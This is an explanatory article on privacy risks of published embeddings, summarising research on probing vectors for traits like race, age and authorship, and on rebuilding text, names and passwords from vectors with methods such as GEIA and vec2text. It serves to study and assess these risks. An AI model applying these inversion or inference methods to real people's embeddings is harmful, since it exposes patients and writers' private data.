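# What Published Embeddings Reveal: Recovering Identity, Location, Health and Private Text

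## What is a released embedding, and who could attack one?

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network called an encoder computes from an image or a text. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots that search a document collection rely on embeddings because a computer can compare two lists of numbers much faster than two documents. Companies, hospitals and researchers also share embeddings with one another, and some put them online for download. A released embedding is one that its owner has published or handed over without the image or text it was computed from.

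Someone with the same encoder and some data of their own to run through it can learn a good deal about the original data from an embedding, even though nobody can read the embedding by eye. Sometimes they can recover a patient's identity or the wording of a message.

### What an encoder does

An encoder takes inputs of varying size and returns a numerical list with the same number of entries each time. OpenAI's customer guide, *Vector embeddings*, shows a few entries from one list: −0.0069, −0.0053, −0.000045, −0.0240. The full list has 1,536 entries if it comes from the model text-embedding-3-small and 3,072 if it comes from text-embedding-3-large. A single entry rarely means anything by itself. Google publishes embeddings of satellite data with 64 entries each, and it warns users that the entries are "not independently interpretable" and that they should use all 64 together, as the coordinates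 of a point.

An encoder computes a sentence's embedding roughly as *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) describes. It looks up a vector for each word, uses a network to adjust each vector to its context, and then combines the vectors into one, often by averaging. In one common scheme for training the network, developers feed it pairs of sentences that occurred together, along with sentences that did not, and adjust its weights until the embeddings of true pairs are close together and the rest are far apart. Nothing in this procedure limits the embedding to information about the sentence's topic.

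"Close" needs a measure, and the usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in u and v. The denominator is the length of u times the length of v, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a smaller angle between the vectors.

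Suppose an encoder with only three outputs computes (2, 1, 2) from a photograph of a dog, (1, 2, 2) from another photograph of the same dog, and (2, 2, −3) from a photograph of a bridge. Both dog vectors have length 3, since 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. The products of their matching entries add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and dividing by the product of their lengths gives a cosine similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89. For the first dog photograph and the bridge, the products are 4, 2 and −6, which add up to 0, so the similarity is 0. The second dog photograph also has similarity 0 with the bridge. Cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions, so doubling every entry of a vector doesn't change it. OpenAI and Google scale their vectors to length 1, so the sum of products is already the cosine similarity.

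### Three public releases

Embeddings usually take up less space than their source data, and recipients do not have to run the encoder, which is the step that takes the most computation. The datasets of LAION, a non-profit organisation that assembles open training data for AI research, show both advantages. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) announced a set of 413 million captioned pictures from public web pages. LAION computed embeddings of the pictures and captions with CLIP, an OpenAI encoder that maps images and text into one shared space, and dropped every pair whose cosine similarity fell below 0.3. The embeddings took up 1 terabyte, compared with 10 for the pictures, even after these were reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. For licensing reasons, LAION kept the picture archive for internal use and told users to download the images from their original addresses, but it offered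 the embeddings to everyone. A larger successor followed in March 2022 with 9 terabytes of image embeddings. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) reported that computing them took 32 high-end graphics processors a week.

Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues published Google's chest X-ray embeddings in *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset* (2023) on PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data. The embeddings were made from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of more than 370,000 X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Google's CXR Foundation encoder, trained to separate abnormal X-rays from normal ones, turned each image into 4,096 numbers, and a researcher can train a classifier on those without specialised hardware. To get the files, a user must hold PhysioNet credentials, complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. Much the same conditions apply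 to the X-rays. PhysioNet's entry for *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* (2019), a version of the collection in an ordinary image format, describes it as "publicly available" but lists it under credentialed access, so "public" here means open to researchers who qualify. Each embedding file also includes the identifier of its X-ray, which lets a user link the embedding to other MIMIC data.

The third release, AlphaEarth, concerns places. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025) introduced an encoder that condenses a year of satellite images, radar, laser mapping and other measurements from dozens of public sources into 64 numbers for each 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's land and coastal waters. These vectors need a sixteenth of the storage of those from the other AI systems DeepMind tested. Anyone can download Google's vectors for each year from 2017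 to 2024, under a licence that permits any reuse with attribution.

In all three cases an outsider could already obtain the source, or at least apply for it, which limits how much the embeddings can add to anyone's exposure. They can still add some, because a photograph's vector remains in every copy of the LAION files even after someone takes the photograph off the web.

Releasing embeddings is riskier when the source data are private. *Insights into population dynamics* (Schottlander and Prasad, 2024) announced Google embeddings of US counties and postal codes, which applicants could request through a form. The embeddings are computed partly from people's web searches and from how busy local places are. Google now requires a paid licence for full-country sets, according to its *Understand the data*. Google's *About Population Dynamics Insights data* says the company withholds the search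 histories and movement traces "to ensure user privacy". Google also aggregates these data by region before the encoder processes them, so privacy does not depend on the embedding alone.

### The belief that embeddings hide their source

Medical researchers often cannot rely on such aggregation, because each vector comes from one patient's scan. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes embeddings as an increasingly attractive format for research across several hospitals, which can exchange them instead of raw images to reduce storage, transmission and computing.

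People release embeddings partly for convenience and partly because they believe it protects privacy. Song and Raghunathan (2020) wrote that it is tempting to think sharing embeddings is safer than sharing raw data, since an embedding is "simply a vector of real numbers". Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024) observed in *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models* that data owners worry less about protecting embeddings than about protecting the underlying text. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, still describe the assumption of safety as common. All three teams argue against this assumption, but it apparently persists.

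In its guide, OpenAI says customers may share their embeddings online because they own both what they put into the model and what comes out. It makes them responsible for the legality of the input, but does not mention that a recipient might recover that input from the embeddings.

### What the attacker holds and knows

In security research, a threat model is a statement of the attacker's resources and aims. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) give a clear one in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*. A hospital has private scans m₁ to m_N and releases only the vectors zᵢ = f(mᵢ), where f includes both the preparation of each scan and the encoder. The attacker obtains the vectors but not the scans, names or diagnoses. The attacker also knows f and has other scans, called auxiliary data, to run through f and get vectors z′ⱼ that are directly comparable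 with the released ones.

An attacker can easily learn which encoder was used, because publishers name it. LAION specified the exact version of CLIP, Sellergren and colleagues printed the command they had run, and Google lists the model version for its satellite layers. Publishers have good reason to do this, because keeping the encoder secret would remove much of the benefit of the release. For example, a classifier trained on released X-ray vectors works on a new X-ray only if the same encoder embeds it.

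An attacker who knows an encoder's name may not be able to run it. OpenAI put versions of CLIP online, but Google at first asked outsiders to apply for access to CXR Foundation. Song and Raghunathan distinguish white-box access, where the attacker has the encoder's architecture and all its weights, from black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and collect the resulting embeddings.

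Auxiliary data are harder to get, and how much harder depends on the attack. Plain text is easy to collect from the internet, but labels for it take more work. For medical scans, Bajar and colleagues imagine a patient who visits two clinics, one of which releases embeddings while the attacker holds scans from the other. The attacker that He and colleagues consider is a hospital inside the collaboration. It knows from its own records which of its patients had a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment, and uses their vectors to predict which patients at other hospitals had one. This attacker does not need to run the encoder, since its training examples are already in the release.

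### Four attacks

**Attribute inference** means predicting an undisclosed property of a person or place from an embedding. The attacker trains a classifier on embeddings for which the property is known, then applies it to the rest. This requires labels, but not names or a second record of the person under attack. Song and Raghunathan point out that with plenty of labels the attack is ordinary supervised learning, which is what people normally use embeddings for. They therefore focused on attackers with only 10 to 50 labelled examples of each class.

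**Linkage** means establishing that two records concern the same person, without knowing who that is. The attacker scores the similarity between a released vector zᵢ and each auxiliary vector z′ⱼ and takes the highest-scoring auxiliary vector as the match. This requires another record of the same person, such as a later scan, and a way to embed it with the same encoder. Labels do not help. If two releases from one encoder cover some of the same people, the attacker can compare the released vectors with each other and does not need to embed any records.

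**Re-identification** uses the same matching step as linkage, but the auxiliary records must carry a name or other identity. The attacker attaches the name on the best-matching record to the released vector. An attacker who can link released vectors to a set of anonymous scans could re-identify the patients if those scans also carried names. A high matching rate in an experiment therefore becomes a threat to named people only if somebody holds named records that overlap with the release.

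**Inversion** means rebuilding the original text or image, or something close to it. For text, a typical attacker embeds a large body of public writing and trains a second network to turn the vectors back into words. The attacker then refines each guess by embedding it, comparing the result with the target vector and correcting the wording. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) tests this method on commercial encoders and lists three requirements: the target embeddings, pairs of texts and embeddings for training, and the ability to query the encoder. Other methods require less. Raelijohn and colleagues compared the main inversion methods and found that each needs either access to the encoder or a leaked set of text–embedding pairs. None needs a second record of the person who wrote the text.

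Song and Raghunathan also studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a given text was in the encoder's training data. This puts the people in the training set at risk, while the other attacks work on people whose data the encoder's developers never used.

### Releases, breaches and query interfaces

All four attacks assume that the attacker already has the vectors, whether from a public release or a breach. Many companies keep embeddings of internal documents in a database from which a chatbot retrieves passages, and Bajar and colleagues treat a leak of these vectors as the same starting point as an intended release. A leak can still differ from a release, because the thief may find no record of which encoder produced the vectors, or may find the original texts stored beside them and have no reason to attack the vectors. Until a theft, the owner of a private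 database also keeps some control that a publisher has given up, and *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* recommends access controls and retention limits suited to the sensitivity of the source text.

A query interface reveals less than a released embedding does. In the setting that Raelijohn and colleagues studied, the attacker types queries into a search system and sees only the documents it returns, in no particular order, and never the vectors. The attacker can work out which encoder the system uses by running the same queries through candidate encoders over the same public documents and eliminating each one that returns a different set. This helps prepare for inversion but exposes nobody's text by itself, and the operator can limit the queries or switch the service off. OpenAI's embedding service, by contrast, returns the vector for a text that the customer supplies. It reveals no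 one else's data, but an attacker can use it to check guesses against vectors obtained elsewhere.

A publisher cannot withdraw the copies of a release that other people already hold. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION took down the dataset and its derivatives and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. Eight months later, LAION (2024) announced a cleaned version that users must apply for, and was still urging laboratories that worked with the old one to switch. Copies also spread with the publisher's approval. A third party hosted LAION-5B's image embeddings from the start, and AWS's *Google Satellite Embedding V1* points to a copy of the AlphaEarth vectors managed by Source Cooperative, a separate data-sharing service.

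Vectors that stay in circulation can be attacked with methods invented after their release. In 2020, Song and Raghunathan recovered 50–70% of the words in a text from popular sentence embeddings. In 2026, *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* matched 47.4% of a selection of health-related instructions in full, after normalisation, from text-embedding-3-small vectors. These figures do not measure a rate of progress because the encoders and texts differ, but recovering a whole instruction is much harder than recovering most of its words. Attacks also now require less preparation. Vec2Text, an inversion method from 2023, needs many text–embedding pairs and a purpose-trained network. ZSInvert, from 2025, uses the target vector and queries to the encoder, and needs no training.

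## How can a simple classifier read an attribute the encoder was never trained to record?

An attacker can train a very simple classifier, called a probe, to infer an attribute from embeddings. The most common kind is logistic regression, which multiplies each entry of an embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose someone holds released embeddings of private messages and wants to know which senders are over 60. Song and Raghunathan set out the procedure in a few lines. The attacker collects messages from people whose ages are public and labels each message s = 1 if its sender is over 60 and s = 0 if not. The attacker then runs these messages through the encoder behind the release, which gives pairs of an embedding z and a label s, and fits this formula to the pairs:

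p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

The list w holds one weight for each entry of z, b is a single number that shifts the total, and p is the estimated probability that s = 1. The computer starts with arbitrary weights and gives each labelled example a penalty of −log p if the true label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0. It then adjusts w and b in small steps until the total penalty stops falling. Vectors from text-embedding-3-small have 1,536 entries, so the computer fits 1,537 numbers, including b. The attacker then applies the fitted formula to each released vector.

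For example, suppose an embedding has three entries, z = (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), and fitting produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.2. The weighted sum is 1.2 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3, and adding b gives a score of 1.1. Since exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, the probability is 1/1.33, or about 0.75. An attacker with a cut-off of 0.5 would classify this sender as over 60. If the message had been one of the labelled examples, its penalty would have been 0.29 for a sender over 60 and 1.39 otherwise.

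A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, which is the cut-off. The embeddings with that score form a flat boundary, so researchers call such a probe linear. For a trait with several possible values, the probe uses a set of weights for each value, and the attacker picks the value with the highest score. A non-linear probe is a small neural network, which can also fit curved boundaries.

A probe combines all the entries of a vector, so no single entry has to stand for age. Google's warning that the entries of its satellite vectors mean little separately therefore doesn't rule out probing them. The attack works if people over 60 tend to score higher than other people along some direction in the space, whatever else varies along it.

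### Why training keeps attributes nobody asked for

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, call it "overlearning" when a network trained for one simple task also encodes sensitive attributes outside that task. They trained networks on narrow tasks, took the vector from the last layer before the answer, and fitted probes to it. The table compares some of their probes with always guessing the most common value.

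| What the network learned to predict | What the probe predicted | Most common value | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender, from a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Age of a tweet's author | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Score given in a Yelp review | Which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Mortality risk, from medical records | Age, in nine bands | 16.0% | 32.5% |

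A classifier can read an attribute from an embedding even when that attribute did not help with the encoder's task. Race would help a network predict gender if, for example, most of the women in the photographs were of one race. But the tasks and attributes in the table were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, so that race could not help at all. Probes on those networks still predicted the race of new faces with 61–62% accuracy, about the same as before.

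The attacker in these experiments had labelled data amounting to half the target network's own training set, and used a two-layer network as the probe. The figures show what someone can extract with ample data, and an attacker with a few dozen examples might do worse.

Song and Shmatikov looked for the cause by comparing a network trained on gender with one trained on the sensitive attribute. The early layers of both networks learned very similar features early in training. Recognising gender apparently takes general features of faces, which work just as well for recognising race or a particular person. They conjectured that varied data push a network towards such features. Their evidence, which fits the conjecture but does not prove it, is that a gender classifier trained on 500 people ended up further from its random starting point than one trained on 50 people with the same number of pictures.

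Training can also lead general-purpose encoders to keep personal traits. Many of them learn to distinguish true pairs of sentences from false ones, a method called contrastive learning. Song and Raghunathan point out that the sentences in a true pair usually have the same author. Anything constant in an author's writing therefore helps to match true pairs, and training strengthens it. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) demonstrates this mechanism in encoders for recordings of moving systems, where each recording contained its own slow-changing noise. When false pairs combined different recordings, the encoders organised their vectors around the noise, and probes could not recover the motion. When false pairs came from the same recording, the noise no longer helped to distinguish them from true pairs, and probes could recover the motion. An author's habits of style resemble that noise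 because they are steady within a text and differ between texts.

Some information survives even when training does not reward it. *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (2025) reports that linear classifiers could recover details of a picture that the contrastive task did not require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found the same in controlled tests on language and called it incidental encoding. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that a probe can decode a good deal even from the vectors of randomised networks. An encoder loses detail when its vector has no room for it or when training penalises it, and ordinary training does not penalise traces of the author's age or sex. This makes it less surprising that Bajar and colleagues could predict patients' sex from brain-scan embeddings whose encoders had never been trained on it.

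### Authorship from a few labelled sentences

Song and Shmatikov studied networks trained on labelled data for one task. A year later, Song and Raghunathan tried inversion, attribute inference and membership inference attacks on general-purpose text encoders.

The inversion result, 50–70% of the words in a sentence, is an F1 score, which combines the share of guessed words that were in the sentence with the share of the sentence's words that the attack found. It ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" count as the same answer. Membership inference was weaker. Its score is the share of training texts correctly flagged minus the share of other texts wrongly flagged, so random guessing scores 0. The score stayed below 0.1 for single pairs of sentences and reached about 0.3 for whole books with unusual sentences.

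Song and Raghunathan tested attribute inference on authorship. They took sentences by 100 to 800 authors from BookCorpus, a collection of 14,000 books, and gave the attacker 10 to 50 labelled sentences by each author. The attacker used these to train a linear probe to attribute other sentences. An answer counted as correct if the true author was among the probe's top five guesses, so random guessing would succeed 5% of the time with 100 authors and about 0.6% with 800. Probes on the contrastive encoders were 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as probes on encoders trained in other ways and as earlier methods of identifying authors by style.

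One of those earlier methods trained a network directly on the raw sentences, so an attacker with only the vectors did better than one with the text. The vectors contain no more information than the sentences, and anyone with the text could embed it. But the encoder had already learned from 40 million sentences which differences between texts tend to persist, and ten labelled examples are too few to teach a new network that. The experiment may somewhat overstate the attack's accuracy, because labelled and target sentences could come from the same book. Recurring character names and settings would then help identify the author, as well as style.

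### Race and gender in vectors from clinical notes

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, ran a more tightly controlled test of whether people could work out a patient's race from vectors of medical text. In their scenario, a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. It restricts access to the notes but stores vectors from the model for search, monitoring or auditing, where people without access to the notes may see them.

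Liu and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta that anyone can download, on de-identified discharge notes from the Boston hospital where the MIMIC-CXR data came from. The input did not include the hospital's database entry for race. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each. The researchers tested two ways of getting a single vector for each note. One used the vector of the last token, just before the model starts to write, and the other averaged the vectors of all the tokens, as many text encoders do.

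In the full data, 72% of the notes were about patients the hospital had recorded as White, so a probe could score 72% by answering "White" every time. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues drew equal numbers of notes from five recorded groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other. Guessing would then be right 20% of the time. They trained the probes on 20,000 notes and tested them on 2,500, with no patient in both sets.

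The last-token vector contained very little information about the attribute. Probes on it scored between 21% and 24%, depending on the set-up. With the ordinary summarising prompt, a non-linear probe reached 23.6% (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 25.3%). That is about 590 correct answers, where chance would give 500, a small gain but unlikely to be luck. The averaged vector contained more, and probes on it scored between about 27% and 35%. The non-linear probe beat the linear one in some set-ups and lost to it in others. Probes still scored above chance when the model was instructed to stay neutral about demographics.

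For comparison with the averaged vector's score of about one in three, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts from the summaries that hospital staff had written, and it scored 33%. The averaged vector therefore revealed about as much about recorded race as the wording of an ordinary summary. Explicit mentions cannot explain much of this kind of signal, at least in the model's own summaries, because fewer than 1% of those written with the ordinary prompt named a racial or ethnic group. Liu and colleagues suspect the signal comes from indirect traces such as other illnesses, medications and social history.

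In a balanced test where guessing scores 50%, a linear probe for gender scored 77% on the last-token vector and 99.7% on the averaged one. The dataset included only notes with a section headed "Sex", and clinical notes are full of pronouns, so the probe was probably recovering what the text stated. That is still a disclosure if the recipient of the vectors was not supposed to see the text, but it is weaker evidence that encoders pick up traits the text doesn't state.

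### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

A high score shows that someone can extract the attribute from the vector, but Liu and colleagues caution that it does not show the model used the attribute to write its summary. That distinction hardly matters to an attacker, though it matters a great deal in an investigation of bias.

A more serious problem for privacy research is that a probe can do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving words arbitrary labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising each word's label. A linear probe that identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy also scored 71.2% on the arbitrary labels. They proposed judging probes by the difference, here 26 points.

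With personal data, the same person may appear in both the training and the test examples. The probe can then recognise the person and repeat their label from training, so its test score is poor evidence of how it would do on strangers. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), an audit of encoders for recordings of brain activity, recommends that researchers use different people for training and testing, and report the gain over probes trained on shuffled labels.

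Liu and colleagues separated their patients between training and testing, but not every study reports doing this. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, fitted simple classifiers to embeddings of more than a million Reddit comments. For gender, being from the United States and being under 25, the classifiers' average F1 scores were about 0.25 higher than the scores from always guessing the majority class. But they do not describe separating commenters between training and testing, and they evaluated only the combinations of trait and community that had looked promising in earlier runs. Some comments also stated the answer, with phrases like "I'm a single male". The result supports the claim that comments carry such traits, but the size of the effect is hard to trust.

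A low score is not reassuring either. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarising earlier work on probes, notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the place the researcher tested. Liu and colleagues found that race was considerably easier to predict from the average of a prompt's token vectors than from the last-token vector alone. Someone who tested only the last-token vector might have concluded that the model's vectors contained almost no information about race.

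### What could the attacker have guessed anyway?

*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who predicts the sex of people in a table of occupations and is right 98% of the time. The people are all construction workers, 98% of whom are men, so the attacker achieves this by answering "male" every time. The attack is much more accurate than a coin toss, but it reveals nothing beyond common knowledge about construction workers.

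This mistake appears in published research. Francis and Wagner describe a 2014 attack on a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The attack's precision was 22% better than that of guesses based only on how common each value was, but only 3% better than that of the same attack on people whose data the model had never seen. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, found that in three of four settings, three of the attacks they tested did worse than always guessing the most common value. These attacks targeted trained models. A probe has more information to use, because it works on a vector computed from the victim's own data, but its results still need a fair comparison.

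For released embeddings, the baseline is the best guess an attacker could make without the vector, from facts such as the person's name, neighbourhood or choice of clinic, so it depends on what the attacker already knows. Jayaraman and Evans had attackers pick out the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic from a set of Texas hospital records, and found that attackers who started with less data gained more from the model. Attackers who already had 5,000 similar records were correct on 62% of their picks without the model and 64% with full access to it. Attackers with only 50 records were correct on 24% without the model and 50% with it.

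A balanced test like the one on clinical notes deliberately leaves out how common each group is. It shows whether the vectors carry a signal. But in a hospital where 72% of patients are White, a weak signal would seldom justify guessing any other race, so a real attacker might do little better with the vectors than without them.

### Rare traits

A probe's flags are more likely to be wrong when few people have the trait, as with an uncommon disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom the probe flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the probe does not flag. Suppose both are 90% and 1% of the 10,000 people in a release have the trait.

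Of the 100 people with the trait, the probe flags 90. Of the 9,900 without it, the probe wrongly flags 10%, which is 990 people. The attacker ends up with a list of 1,080 names or record numbers, of which 90 are right, or about 8%. In general, if π is the share of people with the trait,

share of flagged people who have the trait = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

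In a balanced test, where half the people have the trait, 90% of those the same probe flagged would have it. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because a rule that never flags anyone classifies 99% of the 10,000 people correctly, compared with 90% for this probe.

Even if only 8% of the people flagged have the trait, that is eight times the rate in the whole group, which may be enough for an advertiser or insurer who wants to sort people by risk. But it is weak evidence about any one person, and an attacker who acts on the list of flagged people will mostly harm people who do not have the trait.

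The attacker can flag fewer people by raising the cut-off from 0.5 to, say, 0.99, which keeps only the most confident predictions. If that lowered sensitivity to 30% but raised specificity to 99.9%, the probe would flag 30 people correctly and about 10 wrongly, so about three quarters of those flags would be correct. Whether a real probe can reach such figures depends on how cleanly the vectors separate at the extremes, which an average score does not show. Francis and Wagner cite an attack on published US census tables that could predict race with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population. They argue that researchers should report how often an attack is right at each level of confidence and how many people it covers.

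## Can the original text be rebuilt from its embedding?

A probe predicts only the attribute it was trained on, such as whether a writer is over 60. An attacker who rebuilds the text can read everything in it, including facts that nobody thought to train a probe for. Attackers can often recover a single sentence word for word. For a paragraph, they usually recover the subject and many of the words. There is little evidence on whether longer texts stored as one vector can be rebuilt.

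### From word lists to sentences

The inversion attacks that Song and Raghunathan tried in 2020 returned an unordered set of words. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, reran two such attacks on newer encoders. One used a network that estimated separately how likely each word in the vocabulary was to be in the sentence, and the other used a network that produced words one at a time. Both mostly returned words like "to" and "the". They recovered fewer than 3% of named entities, such as people, places and organisations, which are often what an attacker wants most.

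Li and colleagues proposed using a language model to write out the sentence, and called this GEIA, for generative embedding inversion attack. A language model normally looks up a vector for each token so far and predicts the next token from those vectors. In GEIA, the sentence's embedding takes the place of the first token's vector, after an extra layer of weights has adjusted its length if necessary. The attacker embeds a large set of sentences and trains the model to follow each embedding with the sentence it came from, by minimising

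L = −Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | f(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here f(x) is the embedding of sentence x, and wᵢ is the token at position i. Each term penalises the model for giving the true next token a low probability. To attack a released vector, the attacker gives the model only that vector, and the model generates tokens until it produces an end marker.

Li and colleagues recovered 28–56% of the named entities in lines of casual chat, depending on the encoder, and 15–18% of those in sentences from Wikipedia. Guesswork cannot explain this, because a language model given the first word of a chat line and the whole conversation before it, but no embedding, reproduced only 23% of the line's words. Their attack, GEIA, reproduced 60–72%, though it had the advantage of training on sentences from the same collections as the targets.

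Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*. Their GEIA scores were within about 1–2% of the originals, but the older attacks did much better than Li and colleagues had reported. On the Wikipedia sentences, the word-by-word attack had a slightly higher F1 score than GEIA but recovered fewer than 3% of the named entities, against 12–17% for GEIA. An attack can score well by recovering common words, so the 50–70% of words that Song and Raghunathan recovered probably overstates how much private information their attack exposed.

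### The correction loop in vec2text

A GEIA attacker generates a sentence but has no way to improve it. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that improves its guesses, vec2text, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It assumes that the attacker can run the encoder f, and so can embed any guess and compare the result with the target vector e. The attacker searches for the text x with the highest cos(f(x), e). If that similarity reaches 1, the guess is almost certainly right, because different texts very rarely have the same embedding. The attacker cannot try every text, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴³ texts of 32 tokens. Morris and colleagues therefore trained one network to make a first guess and another to correct it.

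Both networks are versions of T5, a language model that turns one sequence of tokens into another. For the first guess, a small extra network converts e into 16 vectors, which T5 processes as if they were tokens. Morris and colleagues trained this first-guess model on 5 million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens. On its own, the model got about two thirds of the tokens in a passage right, but it never recovered a whole passage.

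The attacker then embeds the guess to get a second vector, ê, and subtracts it from the target, e. The difference e − ê is the direction in which the guess's embedding has to move. The second network, the corrector, receives e, ê and e − ê as 16 vectors each, along with the n tokens of the guess, so its input has 48 + n positions. Morris and colleagues generated a first guess for every training passage, embedded the guesses and trained the corrector to output the true passage. It learns to make a single correction, but the attacker can apply it repeatedly, embedding each new guess.

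They show this on a sentence about the artist Nabo Gass, which gives a birth date, a birthplace and an occupation.

| Guess | Birth date | Birthplace | Occupation | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
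| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The third guess lacks only a comma, and the fourth is exact.

The attacker can also pursue several guesses at once, a technique called beam search. With a beam of width b, the attacker keeps b guesses, generates b corrections of each, embeds all b × b results and keeps the b closest to the target. A width of 8 means up to 64 candidates in every round. This made a large difference to how many texts Morris and colleagues recovered exactly:

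| Encoder and text | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 0.0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, web passages, about 32 tokens | 0.0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| text-embedding-ada-002, web passages, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

GTR-base is an encoder that anyone can download, and text-embedding-ada-002 was a commercial service. The 92% figure comes from the most favourable of the three settings. The results date from 2023 and cover encoders of that time.

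Most of the improvement comes from embedding the guesses. In a separate test, a corrector with this feedback recovered 52.0% of passages exactly after 50 rounds without beam search, while one given only the text of its previous guess recovered 4.2%. The quality of the first guess hardly matters. The attack still recovered 49.8% of passages in 20 rounds when it started from the word "the" repeated 32 times.

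The attack already took little money and computing time in 2023. Embedding 5 million training documents of 70 tokens each with OpenAI's service cost $35, and the slowest network to train took about two days on four graphics processors.

### Names, passwords and a second look

Morris and colleagues also tried vec2text on clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a database of critical-care records. The public version contains no names, so they used a copy into which other researchers had inserted fake ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept those with at least one name. Although they had trained the networks on Wikipedia, they recovered 89% of the full names. They reconstructed only 26% of the notes exactly. The first guess contained 11% of the full names, so most were recovered by the correction loop.

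Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025) were surprised enough by these results to check them. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, they ran the networks that Morris and colleagues had released and recovered 94% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages. This confirms that the networks work as described, but it does not test whether networks trained from scratch would do as well.

Seputis and colleagues also tested vec2text on passwords from a 2015 breach. Such passwords have little or no meaning for an encoder to represent. Vec2text recovered 36% of the easy passwords, such as "sandy13", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from text-embedding-ada-002 vectors. It recovered none from GTR-base vectors, and the researchers could not establish why. Nobody had trained the networks on passwords, so an attacker who trained them on passwords might recover more.

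Morris and colleagues found that a small amount of random noise defeated their attack, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an inverter that first learns to remove such noise.

### Commercial encoders in 2026

Elaasar and Lopes published the most recent test of vec2text on commercial encoders, *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, in November 2026. They trained new networks on 8.8 million web passages for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They then tried to recover 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives the share of texts recovered in full, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

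| Text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The same general instructions, paraphrased | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Elaasar and Lopes warn against reading too much into the highest figure. They used keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine" to select the health-related instructions from a public collection of chatbot prompts, not from patient records. Many of these prompts follow a pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, which may make them easy to guess. The experiment did not measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers.

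They also trained each network only once and report no margins of error. With 800 texts, the sampling error on the 47.4% is about plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, but a second training run could change the result by more than that. The ranking of the encoders holds for this one attack, and a different attack might reverse it.

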